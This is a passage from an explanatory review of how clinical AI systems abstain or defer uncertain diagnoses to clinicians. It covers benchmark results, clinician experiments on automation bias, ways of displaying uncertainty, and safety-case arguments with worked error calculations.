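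The rewards act like the losses in Chow's rule. The total reward is usually 0 for a correct diagnosis first given at the very end of a conversation, −5.5 for a wrong one and −3.5 for giving no diagnosis. At that point, naming a disease has a higher expected reward than abstaining if it has more than a 36% chance of being right. A hospital that considers wrong diagnoses more harmful than these rewards imply would have to change the values and retrain the model.

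The tests used 60 simulated ambulance calls and 69 conversations from medical history-taking exams. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right and how often the model chose correctly between answering and waiting. Waiting counts as correct if the diagnosis the model would otherwise have given was wrong.

| Method | Calls: first diagnosis right | Calls: right choice | Exams: first diagnosis right | Exams: right choice |
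|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 76.7% | 79.3% | 51.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 75.8% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| ASPIRE (separate judge) | 71.1% | 57.8% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| Confidence above 0.5 | 51.1% | 73.8% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

A fixed confidence threshold is risky when evidence is still arriving, as the last row shows. The model in that row was right on 75% of the ambulance calls once it had the whole conversation, but on only 51.1% when it first answered, because its confidence passed 0.5 too early. On the exam conversations, the separate judge chose correctly less often than a coin toss would.

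The difficulty has not disappeared with newer models. Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026) and GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI, September 2026) both chose correctly less than 60% of the time on the exam conversations. However, Ge and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave them instructions but no training for the task. With only 69 conversations, small differences between the methods mean little.

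A clinician with emergency training, who knew the correct diagnoses, also reviewed DoC's output on the 60 ambulance calls. The clinician rated it helpful in 35 calls, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. Eleven of the 25 neutral or harmful ratings were for wrong diagnoses, and most of the others concerned timing, failure to answer or later changes of diagnosis.

### Disagreement among prompts in Ugandan epilepsy care

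Waiting will not help if the model has all the facts but lacks the knowledge to use them. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, found such a gap when they asked general-purpose models to choose drugs for children with epilepsy in Uganda. Neurologists who reviewed the models' reasoning traced many errors to Western prescribing habits that did not suit local practice. Sampling a model repeatedly would probably not have revealed these errors, because the samples would share the same habits.

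The MANANA system learns local practice without changing the underlying model, gpt-oss-120b. One copy of the model reads a patient's notes and proposes three drug combinations, a second compares them with the doctor's prescription, and a third turns recurring errors into written instructions. Fifteen rounds on 50 patients produce a series of prompts. The system selects the five prompts that did best on 20 other patients, runs each one on every new case, and measures how far the answers agree.

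A drug combination gets 0.85 points when the model ranks it first in response to a prompt, 0.11 when it ranks it second and 0.04 when it ranks it third. The system averages these points over the five prompts, giving more weight to the prompts that did better. Suppose the weights are equal, and the model ranks valproate first with four prompts and second with the fifth. Valproate's score is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.70. If this is below the chosen threshold, a specialist decides.

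Combining the prompts raised agreement with the doctors' prescriptions from 66% to 70% in one group of patients and from 73% to 75% in another. Rajesh and colleagues report that the system's precision was 95% on the most confident half of cases and 99% on the most confident quarter. These figures measure agreement with the prescribing doctor, not whether the children's seizures stopped. The system also received earlier prescriptions, so some of the confident cases may be patients who stayed on the same drugs. The five prompts come from the same model and the same 50 patients, so they may share errors. As with an ensemble of neural networks, an error that all of them share produces no disagreement.

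### Rare diseases and answers that are nearly all wrong

Sometimes a model gives too few correct answers for any confidence signal to identify. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested language models on 2,000 patients with genetic diseases, 939 of whom had diseases that affect fewer than about one person in 100,000. The models received a list of each patient's findings and returned five ranked diagnoses.

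If a model's top answer is right for a share p of all patients, and the system answers a share c of them, its accuracy on the accepted cases cannot exceed

min(1, p/c).

Llama-3.1-8B was right for 4.6% of the patients with these very rare diseases, or 46 out of every 1,000. If the system answers 100 of the 1,000, at most 46 of its answers can be right, even if its confidence scores rank every right answer above every wrong one. Re-ranking changes which answers the system gives but does not correct wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked its answers well, with an AUC of 0.90, but its accuracy was 4.3%, so at most 43% of its answers could be right if it also answered 100 of every 1,000 patients. The same limit applies to recalibration and conformal prediction if they keep the same top answers. The hospital needs a better model, a lower target or a longer list of candidates.

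All eight small general-purpose models fell short of the accuracy needed for a target of 50% at this acceptance rate. Larger and newer models were accurate enough to make the target possible, with versions of DeepSeek-V4 right for 15.8% to 22.4% of the same patients. The shortfall therefore applies to models that a hospital can easily run on its own computers, not to language models in general.

When a program scores every disease on a fixed list, the gap between the two highest scores can be better than the highest score at indicating whether the first answer is right. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Exomiser, a program that clinicians use to find disease genes. Exomiser ranked the right answer first for 13.3% of the patients with very rare diseases. It did so for 29.0% of patients in the tenth with the largest gaps, but for at most 4.3% in the tenth with the highest top scores.

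The gap between the top two scores works better because it removes anything that raises all of a patient's scores together, such as a long list of findings. But it also hides whether the scores are low, which may mean that no disease on the list fits. Scores of 9 and 8 have the same gap as scores of 3 and 2. In a test on searching scientific abstracts, the gap was better than the top score at predicting whether the first result was right, but worse at predicting whether the collection contained any relevant abstract. Conformal prediction makes a similar distinction between confidence and credibility.

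### Missing patient information or missing knowledge

A model's diagnosis may be uncertain because the record lacks a decisive fact, or because the model lacks the knowledge to interpret a complete record. Most of these signals do not distinguish the two. For example, five sampled answers could name five different diseases because the patient has mentioned only a fever, or because the disease was rare in the model's training data. Senge and colleagues' formulas would count the uncertainty in the first case as aleatoric, but *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a system that treats disagreement among samples as epistemic uncertainty and flags cases with high semantic entropy for extra review.

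MedConf, a method by Ren and colleagues, checks whether the information about the patient is complete. They say none of the 27 other methods they tested does this. After the model names a disease, MedConf retrieves medical texts about it, lists the expected symptoms and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said. The model then gives a confidence score based on this list. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, a diagnosis of appendicitis scored 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms were missing. In one comparison, MedConf's AUC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 methods, but some of those performed close to the level of guessing.

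MedConf can identify missing facts, but only those relevant to the disease the model has already named, so it will not list the symptoms of the right disease if the model never considers it. A short record can also make a case look harder than it is. In the rare-disease study, the researchers' own ranking program was right for 19.4% of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings and 24.0% of those with eight to eleven, but its gap-based rule selected none of the 217 as confident cases.

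The right response depends on what is missing. If the patient can supply the fact, the system should ask for it, as with diarrhoea in suspected appendicitis. If nobody knows the fact yet, the patient needs a test. Waiting may not help in either case. Ambulance crews, for example, often do not say aloud what they see on a monitor, so a program that only listens may never get that information. If the facts are there but the model cannot interpret them, the system should hand the case to someone who can.

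A developer could try to tell these situations apart by giving the model each possible answer to a question in turn. If "diarrhoea" and "no diarrhoea" lead to different diagnoses, the question is probably worth asking. If the sampled diagnoses still vary widely with either answer, a specialist may be more useful. This check can also fail, because a model that lacks knowledge of a disease may not change its diagnosis even when given the decisive fact.

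Handing a case to a clinician too early may gain little, because the clinician lacks the same facts as the model. In a separate part of the ambulance study, the clinician diagnosed the 60 calls from the transcripts without seeing the correct answers. After 30% of the conversation, the clinician was right on 61.7% of calls and DoC on 70.0%. With the whole conversation, the clinician was right on 90.0% and DoC on 80.0%.

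## How clinicians act when a system defers to them

The gains that CoDoC and the mammography systems showed in simulations depend on the assumption that a clinician who learns the system has abstained will make the same decision they would have made without it.

A clinician who is told that a case was difficult for the computer might look more carefully, or might lose confidence in a correct first impression. The clinician might also take the message to mean that the system found nothing wrong.

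### An experiment with 259 clinicians

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on acute respiratory failure, a common reason that people with shortness of breath are admitted to hospital. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them.

The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients' records. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to establish the correct diagnoses. Each of the 259 clinicians worked through nine cases online, rated the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100, and then chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

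The clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see only those that the system did not withhold. The screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. A clinician might see predictions that pneumonia was likely and COPD unlikely, but none about heart failure.

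The model made 135 predictions, three for each case, and 75% were correct. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which ones to withhold. They chose 28 predictions with an average accuracy of 10% and always showed the other 107, which had an average accuracy of 91%. Any harm from withholding therefore did not come from poor detection of wrong predictions. A real system would not have the diagnoses, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

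The table gives the clinicians' results on the conditions covered by the 28 mostly wrong predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

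Seeing the wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy from 62% to 50%. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. When the system withheld the predictions, accuracy was 55%, and clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they had without AI. But they missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with the 31% that a simulation based on their unaided decisions would have predicted.

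Nearly all the withheld predictions were wrong, so most of those for patients who had the condition must have been false negatives. Telling clinicians that the model had deferred led to about as many missed treatments among these patients as showing them a false negative.

Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues used to decide how many clinicians to recruit, was 62% with deferral and 63% without AI. The assumption looks much safer on accuracy alone, because false diagnoses fell while missed diagnoses rose, though the rise was not statistically significant. The abstract of the first version, from August 2025, gives the relative increases as 18% for missed diagnoses and 35% for missed treatments.

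The comparison with unaided decisions was not randomised because every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could also have increased missed treatments. The randomised comparison, between showing and withholding the wrong predictions, found almost no difference in missed treatments. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 53% for the 42% figure. The overall error rate of 45% with deferral cannot be an average of 41% and 42%, so the three figures presumably come from separately fitted statistical models, and differences of a few points mean little.

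Even so, overall treatment accuracy was highest with deferral, at about 77%, compared with about 75% when clinicians saw every prediction and about 73% without AI. These figures weight both sets of predictions by their size. For the 107 mostly correct predictions alone, accuracy was 83% with deferral, 81% with every prediction shown and 76% without AI. Whether patients would benefit depends on how much worse it is to leave pneumonia untreated than to give unneeded antibiotics.

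### Misunderstanding, habit and experience

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. The first is that clinicians may have taken deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in the deferral group first had to answer a question showing they knew it didn't mean that. The second is availability bias, the tendency to judge causes more probable when they come to mind easily. Seeing predictions about pneumonia and COPD may have drawn clinicians' attention away from heart failure. If so, the problem comes from withholding part of an answer, and it may not occur when a system defers a whole mammogram.

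The clinicians saw the predictions before they rated the three causes. A hospital could instead ask clinicians to rate every cause before showing them the predictions, so that the predictions could not influence the ratings. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest more training so that clinicians remember to consider the deferred conditions.

Experience with decision-support tools may also help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and treatment accuracy returned to its original 61%. But the study was too small to test differences between subgroups, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often male and physicians. The survey question covered decision-support tools in general, so few of these clinicians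 may have used one that defers. Length of medical training made little difference to the rise in missed treatments, which was 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Years of working with AI could also make clinicians worse at deferred cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, doctors' decisions from before a system was introduced would overstate how well they handle deferred cases a few years later.

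### Silence or a notice

Four years before this experiment, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared different ways of telling people about a deferral. They asked 198 people recruited online to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's own answers were right for exactly half.

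Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Calculated from the published averages, accuracy was about 59% with both and 56% with the prediction alone. Bondi and colleagues think the notice helped because people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

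The predictions did harm because they misled people more than they helped. Compared with no message, seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the model got wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points on those it got right. People already tended to agree with the model's correct answers, so there was less room for improvement. They were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure.

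Deferring to a person helps less when people and the model find the same cases difficult. In the two experimental conditions without predictions, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model classified correctly and on 50.5% of the others, which is no better than guessing. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study showed the same pattern. Without AI, their treatment accuracy was 76% for the medical conditions that the model mostly got right and 62% for those it mostly got wrong.

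The photograph and hospital studies may not conflict, although a notice of deferral raised accuracy in the first and was followed by more missed treatments in the second. Bondi and colleagues' main results do not separate missed animals from false alarms, so the higher accuracy could reflect more missed animals but even fewer false alarms. Each photograph also involved only one question, so a deferral covered the whole task, whereas the clinicians still saw predictions about other conditions. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their findings to hold for every task or level of expertise.

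Not telling clinicians that the system deferred comes closest to what the simulations assume, but a hospital often cannot hide a deferral. If a system handles 60% of mammograms by itself, every mammogram that reaches a radiologist is one it deferred. Clinicians would also notice a blank space where a prediction about heart failure normally appears. Hiding deferrals is practical only when clinicians read every case anyway and the system does not normally display an answer.

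### Confidence scores and lists of diagnoses

Another option is to show the prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, advice from an AI system led inexperienced residents to correct their diagnosis for 4.1% of patients but to abandon a correct diagnosis for 1.5%. A good display of uncertainty would prevent these new errors without losing the corrections.

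Confidence scores affect behaviour, though not always usefully. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants diagnosed breast cancer with an AI system that was right about 80% of the time. When the system's confidence score was low, participants agreed with it less and took longer to decide. When the score was high, they performed slightly worse than when they saw no score, possibly because they trusted the system too much. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who could see the classifier's confidence rated their own confidence at 7.82 on average when the classifier was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. When they could not see the classifier's confidence, the difference was about half as large (7.54 and 7.47) and not statistically significant.

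The wording and format of uncertainty information also affect how people respond to it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged language made people more sceptical of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, so they accepted fewer of them but were no more accurate. By contrast, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites an experiment on skin cancer screening in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty expressed as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 cases like this". If the information is too complex, clinicians may ignore it and treat the output as simply right or wrong, according to *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026).

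Explaining a prediction is not a reliable safeguard either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that in an earlier trial by Jabbour's group, a biased model could mislead clinicians even when it came with explanations. The trial had 457 participants, according to Michigan Engineering.

The results for lists of possible diagnoses are more encouraging. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) divided 62 cardiologists into two groups and gave one group a single suggested diagnosis for each heart recording and the other a set of candidates. The group with sets was more accurate, by about half a standard deviation in complex cases and two thirds of a standard deviation among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. However, this was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which participants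 believe they are using a working system but researchers control its output, so the sets from a real system could be less helpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the answers of several experts and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often also included unlikely ones.

The length of a list of possible answers can show the reader how uncertain the system is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal sets, which are longer for uncertain cases, with lists of fixed length that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks, none of them medical. The conformal sets were also shorter on average, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the information about uncertainty. *Conformal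 Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

A doctor given a prediction set (a list of possible diagnoses) needs to know what the system left out and why. These sets sometimes omit the true diagnosis, and a doctor who considers only the listed diagnoses will then miss it.

### A stated reason for doubt

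A system that can distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty could give the clinician its reason for deferring. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American clinicians what they would want to see for each kind of uncertainty. All could prescribe drugs, three quarters were physicians, and most worked in a single university-associated hospital system.

The survey asked clinicians to imagine an AI system that prescribes new drugs by itself but has passed them a case because its confidence is low. In the first scenario, several drugs are defensible and the evidence does not clearly favour one. In the second, patients like this one are rare in the training data. The survey did not name these two kinds of uncertainty. About 60% of respondents said the scenarios required fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have reviewed both cases the same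 way.

| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs (aleatoric) | Few similar patients (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of competing drugs, with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues call the second choice "abstention". They recommend it when epistemic uncertainty is high because the model then has no validated basis for a recommendation, and showing one could encourage automation bias. The clinicians shifted toward abstention, but fewer than half chose it, and more than a third still wanted the list of drugs.

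The respondents were sceptical of the whole idea, and at most 5% supported letting AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval. But general distrust cannot easily explain the difference between the two columns, because the same people answered both questions. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that many clinicians understand the distinction when someone explains it plainly, and that they would like a system to respond to it.

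It does not show that clinicians would make better decisions. For each deferred condition, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had something close to "patient's clinical data only", and they missed more treatments than without AI. The scenarios also assumed that the system could identify the cause of its uncertainty, which current methods often cannot do.

Prescribing also differs from diagnosis. If several drugs are defensible, a doctor can choose any of them without making a mistake. But if a patient's symptoms fit both reflux and a heart attack, treating the wrong one could be fatal, and the doctor usually orders another test. The survey's options did not include a system that recommends a test.

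A doctor who saw only "the model defers to you" would have to guess whether the case of the 34-year-old woman with chest pain is ambiguous or unfamiliar. If the system listed "heart disease" and "healthy," the doctor would still consider heart disease but would not know why the model could not choose between them. A message such as "Only two patients in the training data resemble her, and one had heart disease" might be more useful. Her doctor could then disregard the 50% estimate and call a specialist who has treated similar patients.

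Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Bondi and colleagues tested such a message. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to different messages and count missed diagnoses and false alarms separately. Some of the messages should give wrong reasons, because a real system will sometimes do so. If the system wrongly told the woman's doctor that half of all patients like her have heart disease, the doctor might see no need to call the specialist.

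## The safety case for deferring when epistemic uncertainty is high

A hospital that lets a system diagnose some patients on its own and defer the rest to clinicians has to justify the whole arrangement, including the clinicians' part in it. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

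### How a safety case is built

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists the notation's six elements, which a chest-pain classifier can illustrate:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the classifier is acceptably safe in this emergency department".
- A strategy divides the claim into smaller ones, for instance one about the patients the system answers and one about those it defers.
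- A solution is the evidence for a claim, such as test results.
- The context fixes the claim's scope, for example adults over 35 in a hospital with a cardiologist on call.
- An assumption is something the argument takes for granted, such as correct data entry.
- A justification explains why a step is acceptable, for example why the hospital tolerates a 4% error rate.

The context matters because a sound case for a hospital with a cardiologist on call may fail in one without.

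*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method developed at the University of York. The method has six stages, from defining the scope and safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to deployment. The top claim of the safety case is that the model meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. For a cancer screening system, the developer has to record the permitted X-ray machines, the clinical pathway and how closely an independent clinician checks the output.

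Deferral belongs to the deployment stage, where the developer must show that the system detects dangerous errors and responds to them acceptably. In one of the guidance's examples, a self-driving car monitors light levels and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. A diagnostic system can similarly monitor its uncertainty score and refer the case to a clinician when the score is too high. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to consider such human fallbacks, and problems such as automation bias, when deciding how safe the model itself has to be. Developers who overrate the clinician may accept a model that is not safe enough.

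### A published example from sepsis treatment

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. This program recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Because experts do not agree on the correct treatment, the researchers defined four decisions they considered clearly hazardous and counted how often clinicians had made them in a large American intensive care database.

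| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Clinicians' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, but a large excess of fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

In three of the four situations, the original program recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians had made, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the program with a penalty for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 decision points, the clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original program recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

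This evidence supports a narrow claim about four kinds of decision on stored records. Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after these decisions, and some of the clinicians' "hazardous" choices may have been deliberate. For example, doctors sometimes keep blood pressure abnormally high after a bleed around the brain. The researchers also did not test the program in the field, and they suggest estimating its uncertainty as a possible next step. The study therefore shows how to turn a clinical hazard into a testable requirement, but not how to justify a deferral rule.

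Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, object that AMLAS concentrates on the model and barely covers how clinicians use it. They start from the losses to prevent, including delayed treatment, and look for clinician or system actions that could cause those losses if done wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. Applied to deferral, this method would cover a system that defers too late as well as one that fails to defer. But it leaves out data quality and algorithm failures, so a hospital would need to analyse the model as well.

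### The argument in six premises

The argument for deferring when epistemic uncertainty is high can be set out as follows:

1. The model's errors are concentrated among patients with high measured epistemic uncertainty.
2. Clinicians do better than the model on those patients.
3. Clinicians decide as well after a deferral as they would without the system.
4. Clinicians have time for the deferred cases, and the delay is safe.
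5. The accepted cases stay safe, for every group of patients and as medical practice changes.
6. Knowing the source of the uncertainty leads to better action than knowing the total would.

Suppose a model would misdiagnose 800 of 10,000 patients, or 8%. The system defers the 2,000 patients with the highest epistemic uncertainty to clinicians. The model would have been wrong about 24% of these patients, or 480, so 320 errors remain among the 8,000 accepted cases, an error rate of 4%. If clinicians misdiagnose a share e of the deferred patients, the total number of errors is 320 + 2,000e.

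| Clinicians' error rate on deferred cases | Errors on accepted cases | Errors on deferred cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 320 | 300 | 620 |
| 24% | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| 30% | 320 | 600 | 920 |

Deferral therefore prevents 180 errors, changes nothing or adds 120, although the model and its uncertainty scores are the same in every row.

### Whether the errors are where the uncertainty is

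If the score contained no information about errors, the 2,000 deferred patients would have the average error rate of 8%. The model would make 640 errors on the rest, and clinicians with a 15% error rate would add 300. The total would be 940 errors, compared with 800 if the model were used alone.

One reason to doubt the first premise is that a diagnosis can be wrong without epistemic uncertainty. The model would misdiagnose half of patients like the man with chest pain, for example. A patient unlike anyone in the training data may also have an obvious disease that the model recognises. Measured scores also tend to respond to both kinds of uncertainty, as the experiments on neural networks showed.

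A developer can reply that the score only has to find errors, whatever it measures. An accuracy-rejection curve from the hospital's own patients would show whether it does. This is a good defence of deferral, but a developer who relies on it can no longer claim that epistemic uncertainty in particular is the reason to defer. The developer should therefore also plot the curves for total uncertainty and for the ordinary predicted probability. If either finds as many errors, the hospital can use the simpler score.

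### Whether clinicians do better on those patients

Clinicians' average accuracy is not enough to determine how many errors remain after deferral. Suppose clinicians would be wrong about 10% of all 10,000 patients, a higher error rate than the model's. If they are wrong on 15% of the deferred cases and 8.75% of the others, deferral leaves 620 errors. If they are wrong on 30% of the deferred cases and 5% of the others, their overall error rate is still 10%, but deferral leaves 920 errors.

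There is some reason to fear the second pattern. Patients who are rare in the training data may also be rare in the clinician's experience. In the chest-pain study of Senge and colleagues, the doctors did poorly on the few patients with high epistemic uncertainty. However, clinicians can draw on knowledge the model lacks by examining the patient, reading about an unfamiliar disease or asking a colleague. A hospital can also send the case to a specialist instead of whoever is on duty.

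These advantages are plausible, but their size varies between hospitals, so each hospital has to measure its clinicians' errors on the kind of patients the system would defer to them.

### Whether a deferral changes the clinician's decision

In the respiratory-failure experiment described earlier, treatment accuracy on the withheld conditions was seven percentage points lower after a deferral than without AI. If the same happened in the worked example, clinicians' error rate would rise from 15% to 22% and total errors from 620 to 760, eliminating most of the benefit.

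The type of error can matter more than the number. Suppose the model's 480 errors on the deferred patients would have been 40 missed cases and 440 false alarms, while the clinicians make only 300 errors, of which 60 are missed cases and 240 are false alarms. If a missed case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the model's errors are as harmful as 1,240 false alarms and the clinicians' errors as harmful as 1,440. Deferral would then increase harm even though it reduces the number of errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a retitled version of the respiratory-failure paper. They note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in this condition, and conclude that hospitals should not treat deferral as a safety mechanism by default.

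The third premise is stronger than the argument needs. The argument still holds if clinicians do somewhat worse after a deferral than they would alone, as long as they still do better than the model. A hospital can test the second and third premises together by measuring clinicians' errors after real deferrals, without assuming that their behaviour stays the same.

### Workload and delay

*Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* divides the harm that digital health products can do to patients into two types, delayed care or diagnosis and inappropriate care or diagnosis. The totals in the worked example include only wrong diagnoses, so they leave out any harm from waiting.

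If each deferred case takes 15 minutes, the 2,000 patients need 500 hours of clinicians' time. This saves time if clinicians used to assess all 10,000 patients, but adds work if the system screens people whom nobody assessed before. Suppose clinicians have time for only 1,500 of the deferred patients, and the other 500 receive the model's answer. If clinicians are wrong in 15% of the cases they see, there are 665 errors: 320 among the 8,000 patients who were not deferred, 225 among the 1,500 whom clinicians assess, and 120 among the other 500. That is fewer than the 800 errors without deferral, but it assumes that the 500 patients get the model's answer without waiting in a queue.

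Delay can be dangerous in acute illness. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients who already had better chances, so speed may not explain the whole difference. If it did, leaving alerts unaddressed for 500 such patients would lead to about 16 more deaths.

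Clinicians may also pay less attention to requests if many are unhelpful. The same review reports that only 12% of the alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model were correct. Deferral has a similar problem, because the model would have been right about 1,520 of the 2,000 deferred patients.

The hospital can set the deferral threshold so that staff can handle the deferred cases, and see first the patients whom waiting would harm most. It can also choose a safe interim action, such as monitoring a patient with chest pain until a doctor arrives. But the number of deferrals may rise suddenly. If a new scanner makes twice as many images look unfamiliar, the system will defer 4,000 patients instead of 2,000, and the queue will be longest when the model is least reliable. The safety case therefore has to cover the busiest plausible day as well as the average one.

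### Confident errors

Even when deferral works well, 620 errors remain, and 320 of them, more than half, are among the accepted cases, which no clinician reviews.

Epistemic uncertainty can be low for a wrong answer when all the plausible models make the same mistake. They may have learned from the same wrong labels, or from a feature that happened to accompany the disease at the hospital that supplied the training data. The fault can also lie outside the model. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley et al., 2025) describes a coding error in software for the cardiovascular risk model QRISK2, after which clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients with incorrect scores. An uncertainty estimate would probably not have caught this error, because a patient record with the wrong codes can still look ordinary.

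Changes in medical practice can also raise the error rate without making the system defer more patients. Suppose a hospital adopts a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, and doctors now diagnose heart disease in patients they would previously have called healthy. The recorded features look the same as before, so the system's uncertainty does not rise. If the error rate among 8,000 accepted cases rises from 4% to 7%, errors increase from 320 to 560, while the system still defers 20% of patients.

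### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Results can improve on average without improving for every group of patients. Suppose the 10,000 patients include 1,000 for whom the model is less accurate and its confidence is uninformative.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Model errors without deferral | 600 (6.7%) | 200 (20%) |
| Patients deferred | 1,850 | 150 |
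| Errors among accepted cases | 150 of 7,150 (2.1%) | 170 of 850 (20%) |
| All errors, if clinicians are wrong on 15% | about 430 (4.8%) | about 190 (19.3%) |

The totals are the same as before, with 480 model errors among the deferred patients and 320 among the rest. But nearly all the benefit of deferral goes to the majority, so the ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's on accepted cases rises from three without deferral to more than nine with it.

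Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested abstention on five image and text datasets, one of them chest X-rays (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*). Letting the model abstain when its confidence was low raised average accuracy but tended to widen the gaps between groups, and it lowered accuracy for some. They explain that abstaining helps a group if the model's wrong answers for that group mostly have low confidence, but a model that relies on a misleading clue can be wrong with high confidence about the patients for whom the clue fails.

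Suppose the model is right about 40 of 100 patients in such a group, and 18 of its 30 least confident answers are correct. If it abstains on those 30, it is right about 22 of the remaining 70, so its accuracy falls from 40% to 31%.

Jones and colleagues also trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. Developers should therefore first reduce accuracy gaps between groups in the model itself, because they cannot rely on a deferral threshold to do so.

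A good epistemic score might cause the opposite problem. If the score is high for minority patients because they are rare in the training data, the system may defer 600 of these 1,000 patients. That could make their diagnoses safer, but most of them would have to wait for a clinician while most other patients get an immediate answer. The hospital has to compare both errors and waiting times between groups.

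### Whether the source of uncertainty improves the next step

The first five premises could support deferring based on any score that detects errors. Only the sixth gives a reason to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

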